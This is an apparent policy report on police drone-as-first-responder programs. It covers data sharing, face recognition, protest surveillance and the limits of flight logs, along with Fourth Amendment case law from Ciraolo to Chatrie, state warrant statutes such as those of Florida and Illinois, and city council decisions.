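Stanley (2025) found in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* that Flock's default contract gives the company a license to share plate data. According to The Next Web's *A California city just approved $3.15 million in police drones*, Flock shared data from its plate readers with US Customs and Border Protection in Colorado and Illinois, though the company says it has stopped. These cases involved Flock's plate reader network rather than its drones, but plates read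 from the air can end up in the same system.

### Face recognition

The clearest document on face recognition is a letter the Los Angeles County Police Chiefs' Association sent to California's Supreme Court in support of Chula Vista. According to La Prensa San Diego, the chiefs wrote that police can combine drone data with data from plate readers and other cameras, and enhance it with "facial recognition software and other AI". Because they were explaining why the data is valuable, the letter is good evidence that police leaders see face recognition as an option, but it doesn't show that any department has used it on drone video.

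In the KQED discussion of San Francisco's leak, New York Times reporter Sheera Frenkel said that local police gather faces for face recognition programs. Neither Frenkel nor the ACLU analyst who watched the leaked flights reported that San Francisco's police had used such a program on drone video. Flock doesn't mention face recognition in describing its drone software. But the leaked video was sharp enough that WIRED blurred people's faces before publishing clips. Police could later run saved video of that quality through a separate face recognition program, and public flight logs wouldn't show it. Steep camera angles would probably make the matches less reliable.

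### Drones over protests

The leaked footage comes from San Francisco and the court-ordered releases from Chula Vista, so neither shows how closely New York's police film demonstrators or how long they keep the video. This gap is important because New York's police are allowed to fly drones across the whole city without observers. A drone at a protest films people because they chose to attend, and it can film thousands in one flight.

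License plate searches are better evidence of police interest in protests. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board cites EFF's finding that agencies logged searches of Flock's system tied to political demonstrations in 2025. A drone that reads plates near a march could add to the records agencies can search.

In California, the Castañares ruling might help the public see this kind of footage. If police send a drone to watch a peaceful march and suspect nobody of a crime, the video probably isn't a record of an investigation. The department could still argue that releasing it would violate the marchers' privacy. New York has its own public records law, so the ruling doesn't bind its police.

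### Whether policies and logs prevent misuse

Police departments say that written rules and records of use prevent drone misuse. Chula Vista limits who can see its video and publishes every flight path. Redondo Beach PD tells residents that it doesn't use its drones to "proactively seek wrongdoing or invade privacy". These measures probably deter some misuse, because an officer who spied on a neighbor would leave a record.

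Records reveal misuse only if someone reviews them, though. In Mountain View, California, more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches of the city's Flock license plate readers over more than a year. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board said this went unnoticed because nobody was reviewing the access logs, and it recommended checking such logs at least once a month. Flock has since announced new review tools, but Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that many of them work only if customers enforce them.

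*EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) argued that the city's police had expanded their use of drones beyond what their written policy covered. The Police Commission approved new rules on October 14, but critics said these didn't protect privacy enough (Kafton, 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*).

A log of reasons is an even weaker safeguard than a log of searches, because an operator can enter a plausible reason for an improper flight. The ACLU analyst calls it "a very thin form of oversight," though better than none.

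The footage doesn't show how common misuse is. Following the basketball players was intrusive, but it may have been within the department's rules. The videos also aren't a random sample of police flights. The leaked ones come from five drones over two days in June, and Chula Vista's 25 videos became public because they didn't show investigations.

Even a random sample would need to be large. If reviewers watched 25 randomly chosen videos and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about one flight in nine, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that misuse affects fewer than one flight in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 videos with no misuse. At 15 minutes each, those videos would take 750 hours to watch. San Francisco would need about five months to make that many flights at its February 2026 rate. The reviewers would also need the call records, since video from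 a drone hovering outside a house looks much the same whether the operator is answering a 911 call or watching an ex-partner.

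## What courts, legislatures and city councils have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether police need a warrant to send a drone to a 911 call. Judges have to reason from older cases about a plane, a helicopter, a heat sensor and phone records. Some state legislatures require a warrant for most police drone flights.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge to watch someone in a way that counts as a "search". If the surveillance isn't a search, the amendment doesn't apply, and they need no particular reason to watch. To decide what counts as a search, courts since *Katz v. United States* (1967) have asked whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

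Even if a drone flight is a search, police may not need a warrant for it in an emergency. They can enter a house without one to stop an attack, and a court would probably let them fly a drone over the house for the same reason. A ruling that drone flights are searches would therefore affect calls about noise or a suspicious stranger more than calls about shootings.

### From a small plane to a cell phone

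The oldest of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Ciraolo* (1986). Police in Santa Clara, California, had a tip that a man was growing marijuana behind two fences, one of them ten feet high. They hired a private plane, flew over at 1,000 feet and saw the plants. The justices held by five votes to four that this was not a search. The yard was part of the "curtilage", the area around a home that shares much of its legal protection, but anyone in a passing plane could have seen the plants.

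A California court had objected that the officers were targeting one yard rather than flying a routine patrol. The Supreme Court decided that this made no difference, so residents gain little by arguing that police sent a drone specifically to their address. But the justices ruled only on what the officers saw with their own eyes, not on the photograph they also took, whereas a drone operator sees everything through a camera.

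In *Dow Chemical*, decided the same day, the Court let the government photograph a 2,000-acre industrial site from the air. Kim's *Modern Drone Surveillance* notes that the justices also warned that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public can't generally get, such as satellites.

In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the reasoning to a helicopter. A sheriff's officer circled twice at 400 feet over a greenhouse behind a mobile home. About 10 percent of the roof was missing, and the officer saw what looked like marijuana through the gaps. Five justices agreed that this wasn't a search, but they disagreed about why, which matters for drones.

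In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that scanning a home with a thermal imager from outside was a search. A federal agent had scanned a house in Oregon from a car for a few minutes. The scan showed no people, only that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. Under the ruling, police need a warrant to use sense-enhancing technology to learn about the inside of a home if they would otherwise have had to enter, "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use".

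Many police drones carry thermal cameras, so *Kyllo* is probably the clearest constitutional limit on them. An operator would normally need a warrant to scan a house for warm rooms. The rule protects the inside of the home, so it is less clear whether it covers a search for a suspect hiding in a dark backyard. The exception for technology in general public use could also weaken the rule, because anyone can now buy drones with zoom lenses and small thermal cameras that plug into a phone. The justices didn't say how common a device has to be for the exception to apply.

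#### Phone records and the 2026 ruling

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because phones go nearly everywhere their owners go and the records let police reconstruct past movements that officers could never have followed. The Court said its decision was narrow and did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

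On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument in *Chatrie v. United States* that Okello Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in just two hours of phone location data. The vote was six to three, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones near the building. The records placed a phone to within about 20 meters roughly every two minutes. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

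*Chatrie* weakens the argument that a drone flight is too short to be a search. The majority rejected any "grace period" for brief surveillance, partly because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. It also repeated that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what the police find, so a department can't defend a flight just by pointing out that the camera recorded nothing intimate.

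But the case was about phone records, and a drone following a car is closer to *United States v. Knotts* (1983). There, police used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court found no search because anyone could have seen the car on public roads. The *Chatrie* majority didn't overrule *Knotts*, explaining that the beeper was a simple device and the surveillance had stayed on public roads, while people also carry phones into homes.

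The ruling is probably more useful against stored drone data than against a single live flight. A major concern in both phone cases was that police could look up anyone's past movements. Police can't do that with a drone that only streams live video, but they may be able to with months of saved footage or license plate records from many flights.

### Does a federal waiver weaken a resident's claim to privacy?

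The plurality in *Riley*, the four justices whose opinion announced the result, relied heavily on the helicopter's legal right to fly where it did. They wrote that they "would have a different case" if flying at 400 feet had broken the rules. A police department could likewise argue that its drone is flying legally at 200 feet, since the FAA's waiver allows the drone to be there with its pilot miles away.

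The votes in *Riley* show the main weakness of that argument.

| Opinion | Justices | Did legal flight settle the question? | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | Mostly | No |
| O'Connor | 1 | No | No |
| Brennan | 3 | No | Yes |
| Blackmun | 1 | No | Yes, unless the prosecution could prove that such flights were common |

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Riley*, Justice Blackmun pointed out that five of the nine justices refused to let aviation rules decide the case. Even the plurality said that flying legally would not always make police observation from the air constitutional. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, which in *Riley* is Justice O'Connor's.

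O'Connor objected that the FAA writes its rules to keep aircraft safe, not to protect privacy. Her test was whether the public flies at that height often enough that people on the ground should expect to be seen. She thought it probably did at 400 feet and above. Below that, she wrote, public flights might be so rare that police surveillance would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy even if it followed every FAA rule.

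#### The case for the resident

The FAA lets most police drones fly without radar because airplanes and helicopters rarely fly as low as the drones do. If that is true, members of the public also rarely look into backyards from that height, which makes a resident's expectation of privacy more reasonable under O'Connor's test.

Ordinary people also can't get the waiver, so a hobbyist must keep a drone in sight while a police department can send one across the city. Writing for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) argues in *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* that the emerging rules favor police, government and corporations over ordinary people. If that is right, the rules hurt hobbyists but help residents in court, because police would be looking from a place the public seldom reaches.

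O'Connor wrote that frequent police flights at a given height would not settle whether people can reasonably expect privacy from that height. Brennan took this to mean that police can't create "public use" of the airspace by flying there a lot themselves. By that reasoning, the roughly 2,300 waivers issued since 2025 don't affect how often residents should expect the public to fly overhead.

Brennan also asked readers to imagine a helicopter that could hover over a courtyard without noise, wind or dust while police found out what people were reading and who had come to dinner. He used this example to show where the plurality's reasoning led. No such helicopter existed in 1989, but a drone with a zoom lens comes fairly close to it.

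#### The case for the police

Because of the waiver, a resident can't argue that the drone was there illegally, as long as the department follows the FAA's conditions. The plurality in *Riley* also mentioned the lack of noise, wind and dust, and a quiet drone causes less of all three than a helicopter.

A stronger argument for the police depends on private drones. Anyone with the right FAA certificate can fly one up to 400 feet over most neighborhoods, as long as they keep it in sight. If a court counts flights by, for example, real estate photographers as public air traffic, the public may already fly at 200 feet often enough to meet O'Connor's test. The FAA's proposed Part 108 could add many delivery drones to that traffic.

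A delivery drone differs from a police drone, however, because it passes over a yard on the way to somewhere else, and probably nobody is studying the yard through its camera. A court could reasonably decide that people who expect drones overhead still don't expect one to stop and zoom in.

O'Connor would also make the defendant prove that public flights are rare, and Riley had offered no evidence that they were. A defendant today could use ADS-B records to show how seldom airplanes and helicopters fly below 200 feet. But those records leave out most small drones, so the defendant would have a much harder time showing how many had flown over the yard.

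On balance, the waiver does little to weaken a resident's claim. Police could already fly at the same height with a pilot nearby, so the waiver mainly affects how many homes they can reach. The growth of private drone traffic threatens the claim more. People on a public street have much less protection from being watched, whatever the drone's height.

### Citywide tracking and single flights

The most important lower court decision on aerial surveillance, the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), concerned airplanes. It describes how the public learned in 2016 that Baltimore police had been photographing the city from a private contractor's planes. The police later ran a six-month version openly. According to Kim, it covered 90 percent of the city for 12 hours a day.

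A panel of three judges ruled for the city because people appeared in the images only as dots, so police couldn't identify anyone from the pictures alone. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven, according to the legal blog post *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021). Applying *Carpenter*, the majority reasoned that police could identify people from the dots' movements. Kim quotes the majority's comparison of the surveillance to "attaching an ankle monitor to every person in the city".

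The program had ended and the police had deleted most of the data before the court ruled in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (Justia, 2021). The court still decided the case because the police had kept the images that proved useful. That reasoning could help people who challenge a drone program after a city has cancelled it.

A DFR program collects much less video than Baltimore's planes did. Chula Vista's drones make about 11 flights a day of about 15 minutes each, or about 2 hours 45 minutes in total, and each drone films one small area at a time. Baltimore's planes recorded almost the whole city at once for more than four times as long each day. A DFR program would come closer to Baltimore's if it kept its video for months and let officers search all of it for a particular person or car.

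Judges disagree about whether police may use cameras on utility poles to watch one place for a long time. In *United States v. Tuggle*, police filmed a man's home for about 18 months. A federal appeals court found this lawful, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, according to Khabbaz (2022). Colorado's supreme court found three months of filming a fenced yard unlawful. In 2026, the federal appeals court that decided *Tuggle* also approved filming a fenced business through a large gap in the fence because anyone on the street could see in, according to Police1.

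The pole camera cases help police less than they first seem to, because those cameras recorded what a passerby might see, at least in principle, while a drone can film over a fence. But a drone usually leaves within the hour, so arguments about months of surveillance are hard to use against a single flight.

### Alaska, Oregon and California

Some state courts have read their own constitutions more strictly than the Supreme Court reads the federal one. *State v. McKelvey* (2024) arose after Alaska troopers photographed a greenhouse on a wooded property near Fairbanks from a small plane with a zoom lens. Alaska's supreme court held that police generally need a warrant to use aircraft with zoom lenses or binoculars to look into parts of a home's curtilage that people can't see from the ground, according to Drone Industry Review (2025).

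This rule suits drones better than any Supreme Court opinion because it doesn't depend on the aircraft's altitude or FAA approval, and it treats the lens as part of the intrusion. The troopers were in a plane, but the rule seems to apply easily to a police drone that looks into a fenced yard with a zoom camera. It doesn't cover a drone filming a street.

An Oregon appeals court made a similar decision in July 2025. West Linn Tidings' *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust* reports that the ACLU of Oregon welcomed the ruling as a defense of the state constitution's warrant requirement. The group's legal director said police should go to court before using "high-powered enhancements."

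EFF also lists Hawaii, Vermont and California among the states whose courts have relied on their own constitutions to reject some aerial surveillance without a warrant. In California, where drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs began, the state supreme court held in *People v. Cook* that residents can reasonably expect police not to watch their backyards from the air without a warrant. But under a 1982 ballot measure, California criminal courts generally can't exclude evidence unless federal law requires it, so evidence from a drone flight that violated the state constitution could still help convict someone.

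### Why courts keep avoiding drones

In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, a Michigan township suspected Todd and Heather Maxon of breaking zoning rules and used a drone to photograph their property three times without a warrant. A state appeals court held that this was a search. In May 2024, without ruling on whether the flights were a search, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the township could use the pictures in a zoning case even if the flights had been illegal. Todd Maxon said that everyone in Michigan was now at risk of drone surveillance without a warrant, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), which represented the couple.

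The ruling concerned a civil case, so a criminal defendant in Michigan can still ask a judge to exclude drone evidence. But a homeowner who faces only fines may have no practical remedy.

Keni Mae Meyer's case against Sonoma County, California, ended even earlier. Kim reports that county drones photographed her rural property several times between 2020 and 2023, once while she was partly undressed. The county was looking for cannabis and found none, but it cited her for building violations, and a state judge entered a judgment of more than $375,000 against her. She sued in federal court in December 2024. The judge dismissed her complaint the following July because she hadn't said enough about how the program had affected her, but he gave her three weeks to revise it.

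Meyer needed details that the county had. A judge may dismiss a case that lacks such details, but people who sue can usually demand an agency's records only after the judge lets the case go ahead. The judge in her case also thought that individual officials would probably be immune from damages, because no earlier case had clearly established that such flights were illegal. If judges keep dismissing cases on that ground, whether such flights are illegal will remain unsettled.

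Public flight logs could help residents of cities with drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs answer part of the objection that defeated Meyer. A Chula Vista resident, for example, can use the logs to include a flight's date, time and path in a complaint.

The ACLU sued Sonoma County in June 2025 over the same program. According to its complaint, the county had made more than 700 flights since 2019 and taken over 5,600 pictures, some from as low as 100 feet. The court could rule on whether drone flights over homes are searches. But a win for the ACLU wouldn't necessarily restrict drones sent to 911 calls, because code inspectors rarely face emergencies.

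### Why the FAA leaves privacy to others

Congress made the FAA responsible for aircraft safety but never told it to protect people's privacy from cameras. Kim writes that when the agency issued its ordinary drone rules in 2016, it said regulating privacy would be "an overreach". Members of Congress introduced bills in 2013 and 2015 that would have required privacy assessments and limited what police could collect, but neither passed. No federal law requires police to get a warrant before flying a drone.

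States can't take over the FAA's control of the airspace, so a state probably couldn't set its own maximum altitude for drones. But it can limit when its own police may gather evidence, just as it can regulate wiretaps without regulating telephone networks. In 2015 guidance for states and cities, the FAA listed a warrant requirement for police drones among the laws they could pass.

This division of work makes sense in theory, since police answer to local governments. But a department can get its federal waiver before any local body has discussed privacy, and if a state does nothing, each city or the police themselves decide.

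### State laws that require a warrant

At least half a dozen states require police to get a warrant for drone surveillance, with exceptions that largely determine what a drone-as-first-responder program can do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation lists Florida, Maine, Minnesota, Nevada, North Dakota and Virginia. Illinois has a similar law.

Florida's legislature passed the Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act in 2013. The act bars police from using a drone to gather evidence or other information unless they have a warrant or an exception applies. They don't need a warrant if they reasonably suspect that they must act quickly to save a life, prevent serious property damage, catch an escaping suspect, stop someone from destroying evidence or find a missing person. In 2021 legislators added exceptions for managing traffic, recording crime scenes and viewing crowds of 50 or more.

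The Florida law covers more than backyards. Police there need a warrant or an exception to watch someone on a public sidewalk with a drone, although the Supreme Court would probably let them watch for as long as they liked. Florida's rule for drones is thus stricter than the rule the Court made for helicopters in Riley's case, which began when a Florida sheriff's officer flew over his greenhouse.

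Illinois also lets police fly drones without a warrant to prevent imminent harm, stop a suspect's escape or protect evidence, but for no more than 48 hours. In 2023 its legislature added an exception for calls that a 911 center dispatches. Police may use the drone on these calls only to find victims, help with their immediate health or safety, or coordinate emergency crews. Illinois also allowed police to use them to watch some public events, such as parades, but not political protests.

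| Reason for the flight | Florida | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A man waving a gun outside a shop | Allowed | Allowed |
| A missing child | Allowed | Allowed |
| An injured driver on a highway | Allowed | Allowed |
| A stranger sitting in a parked car | Probably needs a warrant | Probably needs a warrant |
| Loud music | Probably needs a warrant | Probably needs a warrant |
| A protest march of 200 people | Allowed, under a written policy | Needs a warrant or an emergency |

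*Likely results for flights without a warrant under Florida's law as amended in 2021 and Illinois's as amended in 2023. Courts could read the exceptions differently.*

These laws would not affect the best-known uses of DFR. They would make it harder to send drones to calls about suspicious people and disturbances, which are common in Chula Vista's log. A judge is unlikely to issue a warrant for loud music, and the party would be over before the warrant came through, so a warrant requirement would be close to a ban on using drones for minor calls.

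The exceptions also depend on quick decisions by drone operators, who may launch before they know whether anyone is in danger. Neither law makes clear whether operators must turn the drone around if they learn that no one is in danger.

### California's vote before purchase

California's Assembly Bill 481, passed in 2021, treats drones as "military equipment", along with items such as armored vehicles. Before buying drones, police must publish a proposed policy and get approval from their city council or other governing body at a public meeting. They must also report every year on how they used the equipment, and the council then decides whether to renew its approval.

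EFF values the law because it lets residents object before the city signs a contract. A council is in a much weaker position once it has paid for docks and trained pilots. The yearly report also gives the council a chance to end a program that isn't working.

California's AB 481 has few rules for individual flights. A council can approve a policy that allows drones for almost any police purpose, and no judge has to review a particular flight. How well the law protects residents therefore depends on their council. Florida's law protects people in every city but gives them no vote on whether their police can have drones. A state could adopt both approaches, since AB 481 governs the purchase of drones and Florida's law governs their use.

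#### What EFF and the ACLU propose

EFF wants cities to decide whether to acquire drones, as well as how to run them. It also calls for clear limits on use, public logs of flight paths and the reasons for each flight, and regular reviews that could end a program. These proposals are fairly modest, since they would allow a city to run a large DFR program if its residents wanted one.

The ACLU's *Curbs Needed On Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (2024) treats police drones at parades, concerts, marches and rallies as a separate problem from drones sent to 911 calls. Drones cost far less than helicopters, so police could watch many gatherings that they would once have ignored. The distinction is useful because a council could approve drones for emergency calls and still forbid them over protests. Florida's crowd exception, by contrast, allows police to fly drones over gatherings.

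### What cities have chosen

City councils, including those of Chula Vista and Newport Beach, have often approved police drone programs. Police and drone companies make much the same argument everywhere, that officers are safer and make better decisions when they know what is happening before they arrive.

The clearest refusals came years before drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs existed. Seattle's police had bought two small drones with federal money, but residents and privacy groups objected so strongly that Mayor Mike McGinn ended the program in February 2013. The same month, the city council of Charlottesville, Virginia, voted three to two for a resolution against police drones. In it, the council pledged not to use drone surveillance as evidence and asked the state for a two-year moratorium. The resolution required little change because Charlottesville had no drones at the time.

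Both cities were reacting to what police might do, because hardly any American police department was then flying drones regularly. Councils today can look at other cities' flight logs and costs. They may also face more organized opposition. Ludwig reported in August 2026 that residents across the country were packing council meetings to demand limits on license plate cameras and drones, or an end to mass surveillance. Some people had sabotaged the plate readers.

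A crowded meeting doesn't show what most residents think. In a June 2012 Monmouth University poll of 1,708 American adults, about 80 percent supported using drones for search and rescue, and 67 percent supported using them to track down runaway criminals. Only 23 percent supported using them to issue speeding tickets.

The poll is 14 years old and didn't cover drones that fly to 911 calls, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current opinion. The gap between 80 and 23 percent is more informative because it shows how much the answer can depend on the purpose. The same DFR program may send drones to look for a lost child and to check on loud music, so a city that wants to know what its residents think should ask about those flights separately.
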